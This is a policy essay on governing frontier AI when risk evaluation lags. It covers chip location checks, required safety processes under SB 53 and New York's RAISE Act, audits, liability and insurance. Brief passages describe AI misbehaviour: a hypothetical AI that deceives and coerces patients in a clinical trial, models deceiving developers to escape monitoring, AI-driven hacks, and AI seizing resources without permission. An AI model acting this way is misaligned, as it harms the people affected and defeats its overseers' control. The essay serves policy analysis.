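A determined state might also get around the controls by extracting keys or installing older firmware that lacks the new function. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that the Nvidia H100's protection against such rollbacks was probably not secure enough, and that new chips might be necessary. Avellar replies that a mechanism can be worth having even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is convincing for smuggling, where each additional chip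 caught is a gain, but less so for a rule meant to prevent even one dangerous training run, because a single evasion could defeat the rule's purpose.

Exporters worry about losing sales because foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to the US government. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Supporters expect the opposite effect, because BIS can approve more exports if it can check where chips end up. The CAIS Action Fund argues that customers will then have less reason to buy Chinese alternatives, and IAPS expects location checks to reduce the need for bans on whole countries. Neither side has good evidence yet. Some will come when foreign cloud companies decide whether to accept Nvidia's new requirement or buy elsewhere, but Nvidia has not announced a start date or a penalty for refusing.

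Chips that companies have already sold are harder to deal with. Manufacturers could add ping checks to some of them through a firmware update, but smugglers have no reason to install it, and older chips may lack suitable attestation. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores another way to identify individual chips, which might eventually help. The problem should shrink over time. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the function, the old chips would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. During those three years, operators who wanted to avoid scrutiny could still buy old chips second-hand.

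An American law has little effect on chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Supporters can reply that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and that the MATCH Act, another of the three measures, would restrict China's access to the Dutch and Japanese machines needed to make advanced chips. This would delay the problem, perhaps for a long time, but American location checks will become less useful as Chinese chips improve, and customers who dislike the checks will be able to buy Chinese chips instead.

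As models become more efficient, a given ability takes fewer chips to train, which weakens controls on chips just as it weakens a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,600 of the same chips in a year and about 460 in three years. A shipment too small to interest an inspector now could then be enough. The counterargument is that the most capable models will still need very large clusters, as will any company that wants to serve millions of users. Counting chips therefore works better for monitoring frontier development than for keeping older abilities from small groups.

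### What location doesn't tell a regulator

A chip's location does not show what it is being used for or who controls it, so a chip in an approved data centre may be training a dangerous model while a smuggled one does harmless work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would return the same location ping whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

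A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check because they never move. The US government has responded with separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

Avellar distinguishes between verifying location, user and use, none of which involves examining a model. To check users, exporters can search corporate records for hidden owners before a sale, but this doesn't provide continuing supervision. To check use, they can compare a customer's stated purpose with its apparent business. A film studio that orders 5,000 chips for animation would pass if it really made films.

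Export controls do not need risk evaluation because they rely on a judgement about countries rather than models, but one state's control over chips in other countries raises other problems. Export controls also leave out the developers at the centre of the debate about evaluation. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States, so it would require nothing of OpenAI and Anthropic if they trained their next models on chips in American data centres.

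Workload checks could cover those developers, but they would have to establish several facts that a ping doesn't: which chips worked on the same run, whether they were training a model or only running one, how many operations they performed in total, and that no other chips contributed. With reliable records of these facts, the European Commission could check the compute figures that it now largely takes on trust, including those for reinforcement learning.

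That would be an improvement, but the regulator would still be measuring training compute, which is a flawed proxy for danger. Records of the training data might reveal more. For instance, a model trained on large numbers of viral sequences would deserve attention, but someone would still have to evaluate the risk that it could help make a weapon. Alternatively, the hardware could enforce a rule that doesn't depend on risk evaluation, such as a cap on the size of any training run or, at the extreme, a moratorium. Nobody has yet built the mechanisms for this into AI chips at scale.

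## Required safety processes

A regulator that cannot judge a model can still require its developer to run a safety process. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and worked out when it makes sense. A management-based rule requires a factory to find its own hazards, decide how to control them, write this down and, usually, follow the plan and keep records. By contrast, a technology standard specifies which filter the factory must fit, and a performance standard limits how much pollution it may release.

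### Where such rules fit

Performance standards work only when officials can measure the result cheaply. Technology standards work only when companies operate in similar ways and their methods stay the same for years. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules are most useful where neither condition holds, because companies usually know more about their own operations than inspectors do.

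Their best example is meat. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. For that meat, L is longer than the useful part of T. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore told meat and poultry plants to adopt a system known as HACCP, for Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant has to:

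1. list what could go wrong at each stage of production;
2. identify the points where it can control each hazard, such as a cooking step;
3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature;
4. monitor the limit and keep records;
5. correct any failure, find its cause and keep the affected meat off the market.

Nobody has to test the finished burger to know that the oven was hot enough.

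Frontier AI also meets neither condition if risk evaluation always lags behind development. Findings about a model arrive too late to help, and methods change so quickly that a legally required technique might be obsolete within a year or two.

But the comparison fails at step 3. The minimum temperature works because microbiologists established long ago what heat does to bacteria. AI developers have no equivalent number for a model that might pursue aims of its own. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the company understands its risks better than the government does. But if evaluation lags for everyone, the developer may not understand them either, and requiring it to write a plan won't give it that knowledge.

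Management-based rules look much stronger for dangers that come from a developer's own conduct. A developer can find out within a week who can copy its model weights, who can approve a release and how long it would take to shut a system down. These facts also stay relevant for longer than test results do. Even an audit of access controls that takes nine months is useful if the same controls protect the next three models.

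### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a law of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies ways to check. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency in all three states as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

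The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties on models with systemic risk.

The table compares the main duties that SB 53 and the RAISE amendments place on the largest developers. The text of SB 53 is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the RAISE amendments is from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

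| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | Does it depend on knowing what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | The same, with more detail | Write it, follow it, give it to the EU's AI Office | Not to write it, but yes to apply its capability thresholds |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly no |
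| Security of model weights | Describe and follow its own practices | The same | Meet a goal that covers at least insiders and non-state attackers | No, unless the company ties its security to test results |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, plus an anonymous internal channel | No provision | No retaliation, plus yearly notice of the company's policy | No |
| Outside review | Describe its use of third parties and disclose their role in each release | The same | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Yes for tests of the model, no for checks on practice |

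The first row is the most important, and it depends on evaluation more than it seems to. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies "based on the results" of those assessments. California has in effect put the if-then rule into law and let each company choose both the condition and the response. A developer whose tests always come too late could still comply fully by describing its thresholds, testing on schedule and publishing a summary with each release, even if it discovered the danger a year later.

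Security requirements could apply without depending on risk tests, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. If a company's framework reserves its strongest protection for models that reach a certain threshold, its legal duty to provide that protection also depends on testing. A company that promised the same protection for every frontier model would have that duty whether or not it had tested the model.

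Incident reporting mostly depends on events that people can observe, but the definitions of those events are narrow. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The company therefore has to evaluate the risk before it knows whether it must report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. A duty to report near misses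 would have been far more useful here, because intrusions that hurt nobody can reveal a danger before it causes harm.

Employees may also notice trouble before testing reveals it. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects staff who report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

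It is too early to judge any of this from official figures. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's first summary is due a year later.

### Why a company would follow its own plan

Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. First the company decides whether to plan, then whether to carry out the plan. Let *M* be what it gains by carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it brings in, and let *P* be the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan. It will follow through if

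*M* > −*P*

Suppose a developer's framework calls for a month's delay that would cost $100 million, and the state would have a 50% chance of noticing if the developer skipped the delay. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation is at most $500,000. The maximum would have to be $200 million for the expected fine to match the cost of the delay. New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations hardly changes this. The fine therefore adds little incentive to comply, though a company might still keep its promise because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or the reaction of its own staff.

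Small penalties are enough when following the plan also benefits the company. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because wasted chemicals cost money. AI developers similarly have good commercial reasons to guard their model weights, but far fewer to postpone a release.

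Penalties can also make safety frameworks weaker. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. A company can also weaken an existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Coglianese and Lazer describe a trade-off in how much the state specifies about a required safety process. More detail makes the requirement easier to enforce, but takes away some of the flexibility that justified requiring a process. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort", which is hard for an inspector to enforce. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists what the operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards, which an inspector can check.

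California seems to be moving towards more detailed requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards, require independent checks throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are not yet law. The recommended shutdown protocols would be well suited to a world where risk evaluation never catches up, because a company can build and rehearse them without knowing what the model will do.

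### Evidence from pollution and food

Massachusetts claims that its planning law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without a comparable law, so the Massachusetts figures alone can't show how much the law contributed.

*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used a better design. It compared changes in toxic releases at manufacturing plants in the fourteen states that had adopted such planning requirements with changes at plants elsewhere. Releases fell by about 30% more where plants had to plan, but the effect disappeared after about six years. Perhaps the plants ran out of cheap improvements, or planning turned into a routine that nobody took seriously.

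This is the most encouraging evidence for required processes, and some of it probably applies to AI. AI companies that have never examined who can access their model weights will find cheap improvements the first time they look. The rest is harder to apply. Plants could measure their releases in pounds and often saved money by cutting them, but a developer whose risk evaluations permanently lag behind its models has no such measure of their danger. The six-year limit is also more worrying for AI, because each new generation of models can bring hazards that the old routine wasn't designed for.

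In food, the USDA found 10 to 60% less Salmonella after HACCP began, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Both are before-and-after comparisons, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that they don't control for other causes. The meat rules also set limits on E. coli and Salmonella, which officials enforced by testing samples. So even if the regulations caused the whole improvement, planning may account for only part of it. An AI regulator whose risk evaluations permanently lagged behind the technology would not have enforceable limits like these as a backstop.

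### Documents or safety

Critics of management-based rules expect companies to write up procedures and otherwise carry on as before. The early years of HACCP offer plenty of evidence for this view. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspectors only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

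More inspectors wouldn't necessarily have helped. The USDA already had staff in every meat plant, but they had learned to examine carcasses, and most lacked the training to assess a hazard analysis. Two of the agency's largest offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

So few companies develop frontier AI that a small expert office could read every framework closely. But Coglianese and Lazer point out a problem that expertise doesn't solve. The hazards only an insider would spot are also the easiest for the company to leave out of its plan, especially if they would be expensive to fix.

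Supporters reply that auditors can test what people actually do. If a framework requires two senior staff to approve each request to copy model weights, an auditor can check a random sample of the past year's requests, much as a verifier could check segments of a training run. If 10% of the requests lacked the approvals, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such request.

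The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the model's abilities, but she does need enough access to know that the list of requests is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they verify continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Because the levels differ so much, the public can learn very little from a certificate that doesn't state its level.

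Audits are a good way to check whether a company follows its safety plan, but a much weaker way to check whether the plan is adequate. An auditor can confirm that the company ran every test in its framework and applied every safeguard required by the results, yet the model may still be dangerous in a way that none of the tests could detect.

Auditors also have their own interests. Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because they want to keep their clients. The regulator then has to work out whether the company complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed. The sums involved can be large even when the auditor is a non-profit. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens,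 on credits that OpenAI paid for. That doesn't show that METR was biased, but few independent organisations could have paid for such an inquiry themselves.

### Licensed private verifiers

One way to manage these interests is to license the auditors. The government sets the goals and decides which private organisations are competent to check them. Companies choose among the licensed auditors, which compete on price and method, and the government withdraws the licence of any auditor that does poor work. In theory, the government gets technical expertise it couldn't hire at public salaries, and auditors can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. The danger is that auditors compete by being easy to satisfy, so the scheme depends on the government noticing bad auditors and being willing to remove them.

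California adopted a mild version in SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, which requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a separate state commission for AI standards and safety.

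SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier, and its main legal incentive to do so is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system passed an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, which would again depend on evaluation.

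SB 813 describes two different jobs. One is a "covered AI audit", which checks internal controls, processes or systems. An auditor can do this even when the science of risk evaluation is behind. The other is that of a designated verifier, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. If the science always lags, no organisation, licensed or not, could assess those risks in time, and a certificate that a model is safe might do harm by reassuring people. A verifier that certified only practices would claim less, but it could support what it claimed. The FRONTIER Act would also use auditors and verifiers, while the law professor Gabriel Weil would rather give much of this work to insurers.

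### How anyone could tell that it works

It would take too long to find out whether required safety processes work by counting serious incidents. Suppose the companies covered by a law requiring these processes would together have three serious incidents a year without it, and the processes cut this by half. Over three years, the total would fall from nine to four or five, which could easily be due to chance. The difference would become reasonably clear only after about a decade, with 15 incidents instead of 30. By then the companies would have replaced their models many times, so evaluation of the rule would also lag behind the technology.

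Near misses are more common than accidents, but reports of them might rise only because people had started reporting. Unannounced exercises would avoid this problem. An outside team could try to copy a set of weights without permission, or run an AI agent without the required monitoring, at companies covered by the law and at similar exempt ones. If the team succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts at each group before the law, and two years later in 3 of 20 at the covered companies and 11 of 20 at the exempt ones, the law would very probably have changed what people do. The exercises would have to continue past the sixth year, because the effect of pollution planning had disappeared by then.

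To show that the changed behaviour also reduces harm, researchers would need records that don't come from the developers, such as reports from organisations that AI systems have broken into. A fall in break-ins by covered companies' systems per million hours of use, with no similar fall elsewhere, would be strong evidence. If covered companies passed their audits but the break-in rate did not change, the critics would be right about the documents.

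## Liability and compulsory insurance

Under a liability rule, nobody outside the developer has to judge its safety plan in advance. The developer, which knows the most about its model, decides how careful to be, and a court makes it pay if the model hurts someone. Any findings the court needs about the model's dangers only have to be ready by the trial.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, though less so if developers' own evaluations also lag behind. Running costs probably favour liability too, because courts act only after an accident. But an AI catastrophe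 could cause more harm than any company could pay for, and victims might never learn that a model was involved. Both favour regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither tool is better in general and that using both usually helps.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI because it directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI, which is that developers create risks for other people. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

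### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) notes that negligence is the usual rule and that courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category.

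Shavell's basic model has a potential injurer who spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and the accident would do harm *h*. Society wants the lowest value of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and a developer has three options:

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
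| $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| $15 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $20 million |

The best choice is to spend $5 million. A strictly liable developer bears the whole cost in the last column, so it will spend that amount. Under negligence, a court that has correctly set the standard at $5 million will excuse any developer that spent that much. The developer will again spend $5 million, because doing nothing would cost it $30 million on average.

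The two rules give the same result here, but a judge needs very different information to apply them. Under the negligence rule, the judge has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the developer took, whereas strict liability only requires knowing how large the harm was and who caused it. If evaluation always lags, perhaps nobody can say how much care would have been appropriate for a new model, so strict liability suits that situation much better.

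Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose the model is worth $12 million to its developer and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the developer spends $5 million on care, doesn't have to pay for the remaining $10 million of expected harm, and releases the model. Under strict liability, the release would cost the developer $15 million, so it doesn't release the model. This is the better outcome because the total cost exceeds the model's value.

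### Harm that exceeds what the developer can pay

Both rules assume that the injurer can pay in full, which a judgment-proof firm can't. If a firm worth *W* has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and *H* is larger than *W*, the expected harm is *pH* but the firm expects to pay only *pW*. For example, a firm worth $100 billion with a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of $100 million but expects to pay only $10 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk. It would also have no financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

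This problem is worse under strict liability. Suppose the developer in the table is worth only $200 million. If it is strictly liable and takes no care, it expects to pay 3% of $200 million, or $6 million. If it spends $5 million on care, it still expects to pay $2 million in damages, for a total of $7 million, so it takes no care. Under negligence, spending $5 million frees it from liability, so it takes care. Shavell shows more generally that the negligence rule still induces appropriate care until a firm's assets are well below the harm. But a court can apply the rule only if it knows what appropriate care was.

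In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined how judgment-proof AI developers are by asking whether they could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure commercially. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could; smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not; and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. Trout now works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

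But $20 billion is small compared with the damage a catastrophe can do. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could be worse. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. If so, ordinary liability would give developers little reason to prevent most of that harm.

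### Charging for the catastrophe in smaller cases

Weil proposes making the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by having courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of failure. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains the calculation and gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. In Weil's view, the developer was lucky that the system revealed its misalignment in such a limited way, and the award should reflect the harm that could have happened.

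Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion, and its developer can pay up to $100 billion.

1. In the catastrophe, $900 billion of the harm would go unpaid. At a probability of 0.01%, that is $90 million of expected harm for which the developer would never pay.
2. The smaller accident happens one time in a hundred. For the developer to expect to pay the missing $90 million, each such case has to carry an extra $9 billion.

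The developer now expects to pay $1 million in ordinary compensation for the smaller accident, $90 million in punitive damages and $10 million for the catastrophe. These add up to $101 million, which equals the total expected harm, so the $50 million precaution is now worth its cost to the developer.

Weil's general formula for the extra award is

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

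*N* is the expected harm the developer could never pay for, here $90 million. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, $100 million, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause, $1 million. The ratio of *C*<sub>P</sub> to *C*<sub>T</sub> is 100, and multiplying it by *N* gives the $9 billion. Weil also describes *C*<sub>T</sub> at one point as the harm the system actually did, which would make the ratio 1 and the award only $90 million. The developer would have to pay that award only one time in a hundred, so its expected payment would be $900,000, a hundredth of the $90 million the scheme needs.

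The last ratio makes the award larger for accidents that are closely related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of an accident also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. If the 1% chance is split evenly between these two kinds of accident, the average, *E*<sub>A</sub>, is 0.6. The extra award would then be $15 billion for the closely related accident and $3 billion for the other.

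All of this depends on *N*, so the court needs an estimate of the catastrophic risk. The award falls from $9 billion to $900 million if the developer's experts persuade a jury that the chance was 0.001%, and rises to $90 billion, nearly everything the firm has, if the plaintiff's experts persuade it that the chance was 0.1%. Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely that is. The sum of these estimates would be only a lower bound on the total risk, since evaluators might not have thought of every way the system could cause a catastrophe.

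Liability therefore still depends on evaluating risk, but the evaluation can happen later. Weil wants juries to ask what a reasonable person could have estimated when the developer trained or released the model, given what the developer knew or should have known, rather than judge with hindsight. If evaluation permanently lags behind development, perhaps nobody could have made a useful estimate at that point, and a discovery two years later would not change that.

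The remedy also depends on smaller accidents happening. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, objects that harms correlated with the catastrophe may be hard to find. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

Developers might also prevent the warning shots without reducing the catastrophic risk. A comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and relies on the last ratio in the formula to prevent it. This offers some protection, because if the developer in the example halves the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive award per case doubles from $9 billion to $18 billion and its expected punitive damages stay the same. But if it cuts the chance to 0.05%, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is more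 than the firm owns, so the judgment-proof problem returns in the smaller case too.

### The nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance is the more familiar way to compensate victims when whoever caused the harm can't pay, and nuclear power is the usual model. In the early years of American nuclear power, electricity companies mostly refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers wouldn't offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, placed liability on them and promised government help with losses above a certain level. Insurers responded by pooling their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

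*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the current system, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after a nuclear accident. The operators of all licensed reactors together pay about the next $13 billion, wherever the accident happened, and the government covers the rest. European countries have a similar arrangement under the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists its minimum layers as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million that states back jointly.

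Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes much the same for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer and not, for instance, its customers. Insurers could then commit all their money to one policy instead of spreading it over several defendants. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance for that liability.

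Trout argues that victims would do better with a cap set well above what the developer could pay and backed by an insurance policy, because bankruptcy already limits what they can collect. The cap may therefore favor the industry less than it appears to. Trout thinks a limit much higher than, say, $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. People who think frontier companies are moving too fast might see that as a reason for the higher limit.

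A larger difficulty is that private money would cover little of a catastrophe. The first two American layers total about $13.5 billion, or 1.35% of the $1 trillion disaster in the example. The rest would fall on taxpayers, or on the victims if the government didn't pay.

AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that matter to an insurer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. It is obvious when a reactor has melted down and which one it was, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Reactors also stay in service for decades, so an inspector can usefully spend a year learning how one works, but a frontier model may no longer matter by the end of a year's study.

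*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort for the largest dangers, charge developers for the coverage and return the money to the industry to fund safety research. This resembles the tax on expected harm that Shavell describes. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for an accident that costs $1 million, but if the chance of the accident is 1%, it can pay a $10,000 tax. Such a charge raises money before any disaster, but again, it requires officials to estimate the risk in advance.

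### What insurers leave out

Compulsory insurance can work only if insurers sell it. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and insurance brokers told Trout that these policies would probably cover the kinds of losses seen so far, such as errors and copyright claims. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But nearly all policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

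Insurers are beginning to exclude AI by name. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about.

AI may still be insurable. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism at no extra charge. After the September 11th attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they rushed to exclude terrorism or raise their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers later returned to the market with government support and started to model the risk. An exclusion can likewise be the first step towards a separately priced AI policy, and several start-ups,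 including Trout's employer, are selling or helping to price such policies.

However, they mostly cover frequent and limited losses, such as a chatbot's errors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies traditional criteria for insurability, including random losses, a bounded maximum loss and a premium both sides can accept. A catastrophe involving a frontier model fits these criteria badly. One flaw in a widely used model could hurt every customer at once, leaving the insurer with no unaffected customers whose premiums could pay the claims.

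The details of a mandate therefore matter a great deal. Trout compares two versions and thinks the broad one would achieve little. It would require many AI companies to buy policies of around $100 million covering all sorts of harm, and it would let insurers write exclusions. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, wait to see what claims came in and exclude every catastrophe they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

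Trout's preferred version would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for those catastrophes, and could not use a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns. Conversations with insurers suggested that a few might sell a policy of a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10% of the limit per year, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. Insurers probably would not sell much more than $500 million of cover. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or force insurers to create a joint pool.

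A mutual with so few members would be fragile. If five developers each paid in $50 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up eight years of premiums. Trout also suggests that members could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do, which would let competitors examine one another's security.

$2 billion adds very little to what a company worth $100 billion can pay. Trout accepts this, and finds that insurance would fix the judgment-proof problem mainly for smaller developers. The argument for making the largest developers buy it is that insurers would make them more careful. For example, insurers might correct for founders' overconfidence, or pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

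### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might provide some of the money that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put in, say, $400 million, which the entity keeps in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happens, the investors lose their money, and the entity uses it to pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt.

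Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They think investors would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for a risk this uncertain, or 10 to 14% a year in total. If five large developers each paid $10 million annually, the combined $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. They see this as a minimum and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would be half of what the NotPetya cyberattack cost the world in 2017, by Trout's figure.

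The bond also needs a clear trigger. This could be a court award of damages, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. A measurable event would allow fast payment without anyone having to evaluate the model's abilities, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster might not trigger payment. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event freezes the money and a court later decides where it goes.

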